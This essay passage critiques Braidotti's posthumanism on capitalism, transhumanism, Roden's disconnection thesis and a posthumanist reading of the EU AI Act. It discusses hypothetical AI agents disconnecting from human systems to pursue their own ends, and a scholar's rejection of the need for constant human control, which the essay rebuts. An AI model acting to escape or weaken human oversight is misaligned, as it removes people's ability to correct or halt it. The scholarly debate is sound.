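Braidotti offers zoe, the life force shared by all living things, as her answer to companies that trade in life. It does give her a reply to the second premise. She tells Davis that capitalism multiplies differences but always quantifies them so that somebody can sell them. A seed company may offer fifty kinds of tomato and still measure each by what it earns. Braidotti also favours variety, but she values differences between living things for what they allow those things to do and become.

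However, the concept of zoe does not determine which uses of living things are wrong. In the 2022 article, Braidotti says that affirmative ethics turns a collaborative view of matter "into a value", from which she can criticise profit-seeking. But a laboratory that patents a line of cells also has a relation with living matter, and according to her vital monism, its owners and the cells are variations of the same matter. To say that the owners are doing wrong, she needs a political judgement about ownership and exploitation. She cannot get that judgement from the doctrine alone, so her criticism is more definite here than her theory.

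Braidotti calls it "undeniable" that her philosophy resonates with an economy based on biotechnology and digital media, but denies that it merely expresses that economy. She also compares her ethics with accelerationism, the strategy of defeating capitalism by pushing its own tendencies further. Some accelerationists, such as Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, hope to turn computing power against exploitation. Braidotti admits that her ethics is closer to accelerationism than to the shallow optimism of capitalism itself, though she says it has nothing in common with the version that celebrates violence and annihilation. She says affirmative ethics differs from capitalism because it is "opposed to the axiom of profit". This is the closest she comes to a test, and it means she relies on opposition where she most needs to distinguish the two.

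If the test is about motive, it fails in important cases. Braidotti herself says that bloggers, designers and hackers are "the motor of productivity". Many of them write or code for nothing and have no profit motive, but they are still useful to capitalism because companies make money from their work. She adds that we should distinguish the different "speeds" at which theories and new kinds of subject develop, but this does not help much, because people can resist or adapt at any speed.

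Braidotti takes from Deleuze and Guattari a contrast between major science, which serves dominant institutions, and minor science, which comes from the margins. The contrast concerns institutions rather than motives. Susen objects that she caricatures mainstream research and romanticises the alternative. Carrigan adds that she tells posthumanist scholars to get organised so that minor science does not become major, without explaining what they should do. The contrast is also hard to apply to minor science that succeeds. If a company funds a project that began on the margins, the project's origins do not show whether it has become major science.

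Braidotti's definition of affirmative ethics as the building of "mutually empowering relationships" suggests a better test, which is whether everyone involved gains in their capacity to act, including their capacity to refuse. The arrangement with the refugee teachers passes if a university pays them properly, lets them shape the courses and does not make their security depend on saying yes. It fails if the university uses them to save money on permanent staff, however inventive the courses are. The fourth step of the critics' argument is therefore too strong, because Braidotti's definition gives her the basis for a test, even though she does not apply it on page 148.

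Braidotti's criteria give less guidance when they conflict. Drug companies make insulin with genetically modified bacteria and sell it at a profit. Her opposition to profit counts against the business, but people with diabetes gain the capacity to go on living, and she does not say which matters more. She tells Davis that a market economy need not be capitalist, and mentions the digital commons, Indigenous-driven economies and cooperative universities as alternatives. These differ from a drug company mainly in who owns and governs what people make. If she made ownership part of her test, she could welcome the insulin and object to the company's control over it. That would bring her much closer to the Marxists who, she complains, say she has no politics.

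## Transhumanists, analytic philosophers and the technical facts of AI

Transhumanists reason that if technology can make up for a failed pancreas, as insulin from engineered bacteria does, it might also slow ageing or improve memory, and they see no reason to stop at normal health. Braidotti objects to the idea of the self behind this programme, not to people using technology on their bodies. In "The Transhumanist Delusion", a part of *Posthuman Feminism*, she argues that transhumanists remain indebted to the Enlightenment project of emancipation and to "liberal individualism", as quoted by ArtReview's reviewer.

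Bostrom acknowledges that transhumanism has "roots in secular humanist thinking" (quoted in Carrigan and Porpora, 2021, *A critical realist critique of Rosi Braidotti's Posthumanism*). Humanists hoped to improve people through education and culture, and he would add medicine and technology. He also drops the assumption that the human condition is "essentially unalterable", and treats superintelligent machines, very long lives and the revival of people frozen after death as real possibilities. Since both sides agree that transhumanism came from humanism, Braidotti has to show that what it took from humanism is harmful.

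### Who gets enhanced?

Braidotti's best argument is about power. In Mackereth's *Rosi Braidotti on the Posthuman (Part 1!)*, an interview for the podcast *The Good Robot*, she asks "who decides, who gets to be enhanced", by what means and for what purpose. She adds in *Cosmic Bells*, a recent Berggruen Institute essay, that people will enhance themselves in a world that already ranks them by sex and race and where a few technology companies hold much of the wealth.

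Bostrom answers part of this in *Transhumanist Values* (2005), which lists wide access among the conditions of the whole project. He thinks it would be a failure if only a small elite could become posthuman. Braidotti can still fairly ask who will pay for treatments such as gene therapy, because a commitment to wide access doesn't make them cheaper. But that commitment contradicts her claim in the essay that transhumanists consider neither the social nor the environmental consequences of enhancement.

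Her examples make that claim harder to defend. She names Elon Musk as the movement's most visible political spokesperson, and Bostrom and James Lovelock as its "chief scientists". Bostrom is a philosopher, and his best-known book, *Superintelligence* (2014), warns at length about what advanced AI might do to us. Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis that living things help keep the earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019) he predicted that intelligent machines would keep organic life going because they too would need a cool planet. Braidotti says in the podcast interview that the environment is missing from his account, but this shared need for a cool planet is his reason for expecting the machines to leave us alone. Her complaint fits Musk better, at least as she describes him, since she says he calls the earth exhausted and looks for resources in space.

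She also accuses transhumanists of contradicting themselves by being post-anthropocentric when they say that computers outperform the human brain and "neo-humanist" when they talk about values. But someone can consistently think that a machine is better than people at something and still care most about people. Post-anthropocentrism in Braidotti's own sense is about moral standing, which a claim about processing speed does not address.

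The two sides differ more deeply over death. Harvard's Graduate School of Design reports that Braidotti is contemptuous of Silicon Valley's hopes of immortality, and quotes her advice on "making friends with the impersonal necessity of death". She thinks that people who accept that life will go on without them are freer to care for others, including those who come later. That may well be true, but in her own ethics whatever increases our capacity to act is good, and being alive and healthy at 110 seems to do that. She could reply that very long lives for some would use up what others need, but that is an objection about resources, which a transhumanist could answer by finding a cheap treatment.

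### Her allies' technology

ArtReview's reviewer sees the weak point in Braidotti's concession, in *Posthuman Feminism*, that relying on technology to perfect the embodied self brings queer and trans theories "paradoxically closer to the Enlightenment project". If a trans woman who takes hormones is remaking her body by technical means, the reviewer asks, why is that liberating when the transhumanist version is a delusion? The reviewer also asks which Enlightenment Braidotti wants, and adds that picking the one you like looks very much like liberal individual choice.

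Part of this is easy to answer. Braidotti objects to a single standard of perfection, and her allies need not hold one. Someone can take hormones to live in a body that suits her without thinking there is one perfect body or that people without the treatment are inferior.

The point about choice is harder. The usual defence of access to hormones is a core liberal principle, that adults may decide what happens to their own bodies. Braidotti partly admits that she needs this principle. In the interview Mackereth published, Braidotti says that feminists have "repurposed" autonomy, and explains that she cannot say they reject it. Yet in *Cosmic Bells* it is mostly groups that choose: different communities may find their own ways of becoming posthuman, and some may decide democratically against enhancement. She does not say what happens to a member who is outvoted. A liberal would let that person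 go ahead, and without a rule like that, a conservative town could vote against hormones.

Ferrando answers transhumanists more carefully on technology. In a 2013 *Existenz* article, Ferrando treats technology as a human trait, neither something to resist nor an outside power that will rescue us from biology. Transhumanists who place their hopes in it risk what Ferrando calls techno-reductionism, reducing questions about a good future to questions about technical progress. Ferrando also points out that much of the world's population is still occupied with survival. The article addresses the movement rather than a particular critic.

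This gives people a reason to ask other questions about a new drug besides how many years it adds, such as who will be able to get it and how its production affects other species. But it doesn't require them to refuse the drug, and a transhumanist who cares about wide access could ask the same questions. Ferrando and a moderate transhumanist therefore disagree mostly about priorities.

### Roden's unknown posthumans

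David Roden, a philosopher who draws heavily on analytic work about agency and interpretation, doubts that anybody knows what posthumans would be like. His speculative posthumanism is the view that technology could produce agents so unlike us that we cannot foresee their nature or values. In *Posthuman Life* (2014) he explains when something would count as posthuman:

1. Humans belong to a wide system that includes their institutions, tools and domestic animals.
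2. A pacemaker or a chatbot belongs to the system too, because it depends on it and serves purposes within it.
3. Something that comes out of this system becomes posthuman when it can leave and act for its own ends without the system's support.

Roden calls this the disconnection thesis. The thesis leaves open whether posthumans would be conscious or kind, or even whether we could recognise them as having minds. He thinks we could find out only by producing them or becoming them.

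Braidotti's posthuman is nearly the reverse of Roden's, a self that exists only through its relations. The blog synthetic zerØ quotes an outline in which Roden says that posthumanists "may, but need not" claim that humans are becoming more intertwined with technology. For Braidotti, that intertwining is the whole posthuman condition, while Roden is interested in what might become independent of it.

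*Braidotti's Vital Posthumanism* (Roden, 2013) is a review of *The Posthuman* written for *Humanity+ Magazine*, which had transhumanist interests. Christopher, in *My Rosi Braidotti Piece on H+ Magazine*, quotes the magazine's list of subjects, which includes longevity, self-modification and "the Singularity".

Speculative posthumanism creates a problem for the vitalism in Roden's title. Braidotti's ethics welcomes whatever lets self-organising matter do more and relate to more. But suppose a system organised itself so well that it could disconnect from us. It could do far more than before, yet it might want nothing to do with people, animals or the earth. Knowing that it was made of the same matter as us would not help us predict what it wanted, just as it doesn't help us predict what wasps want.

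Braidotti could reply that she values mutually empowering relationships, so an agent that left everyone else worse off would fail her test. That test can judge an experiment afterwards, but it is less useful when a community has to decide whether to run one. People can vote sensibly on cochlear implants because thousands of patients already live with them, but if Roden is right, nobody could tell voters what the experiment would produce. Bostrom faces the same difficulty, since he hopes that posthumans will reach things we would value if we understood them.

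The likelihood of disconnection remains an open question, and Braidotti can reasonably say that drones and patents on living cells are more pressing. She does not seem to have answered Roden's review, but *Philosophy After Nature* (2017), which she edited with Rick Dolphijn, includes his chapter on Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who ties thinking to the social practice of giving reasons. In it, Roden questions whether posthuman agents would have to fit Brandom's account.

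### Two institutes as "major science"

Braidotti's dispute with transhumanists also shapes how she sorts academic research. According to Carrigan, Braidotti's *Posthuman Knowledge* classes Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom used to work, and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as major science, the kind that serves dominant institutions. The Cambridge centre studies threats to human survival such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

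Carrigan says that neither centre's methods have much to do with the posthumanities and that both centres would presumably reject the label. This is not a strong objection, because an institution can serve powerful interests without agreeing that it does. He complains more convincingly that he can find no ground for the classification except that the two centres seem to suit the interests of capital. Braidotti gives no evidence for this, and it is the accusation she is supposed to be defending her own work against.

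Braidotti could have pointed to rich donors. Jaan Tallinn, who made his fortune from Skype, co-founded the Cambridge centre, and Musk's money helped to pay for AI research at Oxford. But rich donors are not enough to make a science major. The Berggruen Institute's *Rosi Braidotti* page lists her as a 2025 fellow, and the investor Nicolas Berggruen founded and endowed that institute. Oxford's treatment of Bostrom's institute also does not suggest that it was part of the establishment. The philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the university closed it in 2024.

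Braidotti would do better to criticise what the centres study. Researchers on existential risk often write about "humanity" as a single thing that will survive or not. Her formula that we are in this together but not the same is a good reason to ask who bears the risks and who gets to define them, whether an institute is rich or poor.

### Claims about a new age

Carrigan and Porpora have a wider complaint about evidence. They compare Braidotti with Ulrich Beck, Anthony Giddens and Zygmunt Bauman, sociologists who announced one new era after another in the 1990s and 2000s. Mike Savage called this "epochal theorising", and he and Roger Burrows described it as an overview "not intended to be tested by empirical research". Savage and Burrows were writing about British sociology, but Carrigan and Porpora think the description fits Braidotti too. They object that she tells readers a great transformation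 is under way and then spends most of her time on the concepts readers will need for it, not that she has failed to learn how AI works.

One of their examples is her statement that new kinds of materialism reflect changes in "the conceptual structure of matter itself". They reply that only our understanding of matter has a conceptual structure. If a change in theory is the same as a change in the world, she has returned to the constructivism she set out to replace. She could say instead that biologists and computer scientists now describe matter differently, but she would then have to show which descriptions had changed and why philosophers should follow them.

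In *Transversal Posthumanities*, Braidotti had already called the posthumanities "empirically grounded" as well as speculative. Carrigan and Porpora know this but answer that her sketches of real cases are too brief to provide that grounding. She does not appear to have replied to them directly.

Carrigan and Porpora give a case where posthumanist ideas did help. The sociologist Deborah Lupton studied people who track their own sleep, steps or weight, and she treated the person, the device and the data as one "more-than-human" assemblage. She found that many took up tracking after a disruption such as a serious diagnosis or the birth of a child. Carrigan and Porpora think one could describe this as ordinary human reflection, but they admit that Lupton's approach kept her attention on unfamiliar objects that other approaches miss. So posthumanist vocabulary does not prevent research, though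 it is no substitute for doing it.

### What Braidotti says about AI

AI is a good test of the charge because Braidotti mentions it often, usually in passing. In the podcast interview she says that computational systems are now faster than "our old neural system". She offers a four-year-old who beats her at a computer game as evidence that "an evolution is ongoing", and cites the philosopher Michel Serres for the idea that technology has wired younger brains differently. Researchers could test this claim. But children who practise a game get good at it without any evolution, and she gives no evidence of a heritable change.

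Later the interviewer asks what becomes of human autonomy when customer service agents work alongside chatbots. In reply, Braidotti discusses Kant, John Stuart Mill, Leibniz and Indigenous philosophies of the earth. Her answer explains why she distrusts the liberal idea of autonomy, but it does not help determine whether the agent may overrule the chatbot or who is blamed for a bad answer.

Her more recent remarks are no more detailed. In Academia Europaea's *Radicalism, legacy, and the future of the Humanities*, an interview posted in January 2025, she says that AI almost epitomises technological progress, praises the European Union for leading the way in regulating it, and calls for scholars to measure the ecological footprint of digital technologies. The last proposal is sensible, but her example is cryptocurrency, which she says uses as much electricity as whole countries. Ethereum, one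 of the largest cryptocurrencies, cut its consumption by more than 99 per cent in 2022 by changing how it verifies transactions. Anyone who wants to reduce the footprint of both technologies has to know that nobody can do the same to a language model, because the computation produces the answers.

Neither that interview nor *Cosmic Bells* discusses generative models, which produce text and images. Other posthumanists have discussed them. In *Humanism strikes back?* (2025), Cadman, Tanner and Pang question the enthusiasm of scholars who welcomed AI because it might unsettle humanist ideas.

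A philosopher can write well about power and technology without knowing how to train a neural network, and much of what Braidotti says about ownership and democratic control would hold however AI was engineered. Her theory of the subject depends more on the technical details. She insists that subjects are embodied and located somewhere. One language model can hold thousands of separate conversations at once, on machines in several countries. It is not obvious whether this is one candidate for a subject, thousands or none, and she would need some of the technical facts even to pose the question properly.

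### Rereading the EU AI Act

The theory has at least one detailed application. In *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Krištofík (2026), a legal scholar at Masaryk University, uses it to criticize the European Union's AI Act, which promises "human-centric" AI. The expert group that did the preparatory work for the Act defined the term by the "unique and inalienable moral status" of human beings. Krištofík thinks this definition sets people against machines and takes an independent, rights-holding individual as the model of a person.

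Krištofík takes his critique of that individual largely from Braidotti. His alternative draws at least as much on Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who sat on the expert group and later called its human-centric approach both "anachronistic" and "trivially true". Floridi gives inherent value to everything that exists as information. Krištofík connects Braidotti and Floridi through their shared use of Spinoza, but their views are less compatible than he suggests. He reads Floridi as giving all these entities equal value, while Braidotti says in *Cosmic Bells* that hers is "not a flat ontology" and allows for what is specific to humans.

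Krištofík does not want to scrap the Act. He would have regulators read it differently:

| Part of the Act | His reading |
|---|---|
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Continuous accountability shared among developers, users and others, with no single point of control |
| Explainability (which he finds in Articles 13 and 17) | Enough information for everyone affected to take part in governing the system |
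| Environmental protection | Impact assessment from the start |
| Fundamental rights | An explicit check on whose interests the rules leave out |
| Enforcement bodies | Constant monitoring, and a voice for groups now excluded |

The fourth of these draws most on Braidotti and is probably the most useful. Krištofík borrows an example from John Williams, who studies autonomous weapons. Debates about "meaningful human control" focus on the person operating the weapon and leave out the people living under the drones. The Act has a similar gap, because it requires some organisations to list the groups that a high-risk system may affect but not to consult them. A duty to consult would be a real change, though Krištofík does not draft one.

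It is harder to see what his idea of shared oversight would change. He suggests it could mean transparency duties for developers, continuing monitoring and wider understanding of the system among its users, but the Act already contains versions of all three. His reading of explainability also leaves out Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions about them that AI systems help to make.

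The real difference is that Krištofík rejects the assumption that humans must always be in control of AI, partly because many machine-learning systems are too opaque for anyone to supervise properly. He cites Francesco Gualdi and Antonio Cordella's study of courts, where accountability improved once judges' workflows fully incorporated AI. But people can stop a machine they do not understand, and Article 14 requires that they be able to do so, with a stop button or something similar.

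Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system starts refusing nearly everyone from one district. Under Article 14, somebody at the bank should be able to override or halt it. Krištofík would have the developer, the bank, the regulator and the applicants share information about the problem, which would help them find the fault. He does not say which of them must switch the system off, how quickly, or who must compensate the applicants it refused.

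Susen's worry about moral agency has practical consequences here. Carrigan and Porpora warned that the legal standing Braidotti wants for nonhumans could benefit companies as well as rivers. If a manufacturing robot were a legal subject, a firm might use the robot's status to defend itself when workers challenged their redundancies. Krištofík avoids that version of the problem because he sets aside legal personhood for AI, but a bank could still say that the whole assemblage had refused the loans. To prevent this, his shared accountability would need a rule that names a person or company who has to answer, and the Act's human-centred provisions already partly supply one.
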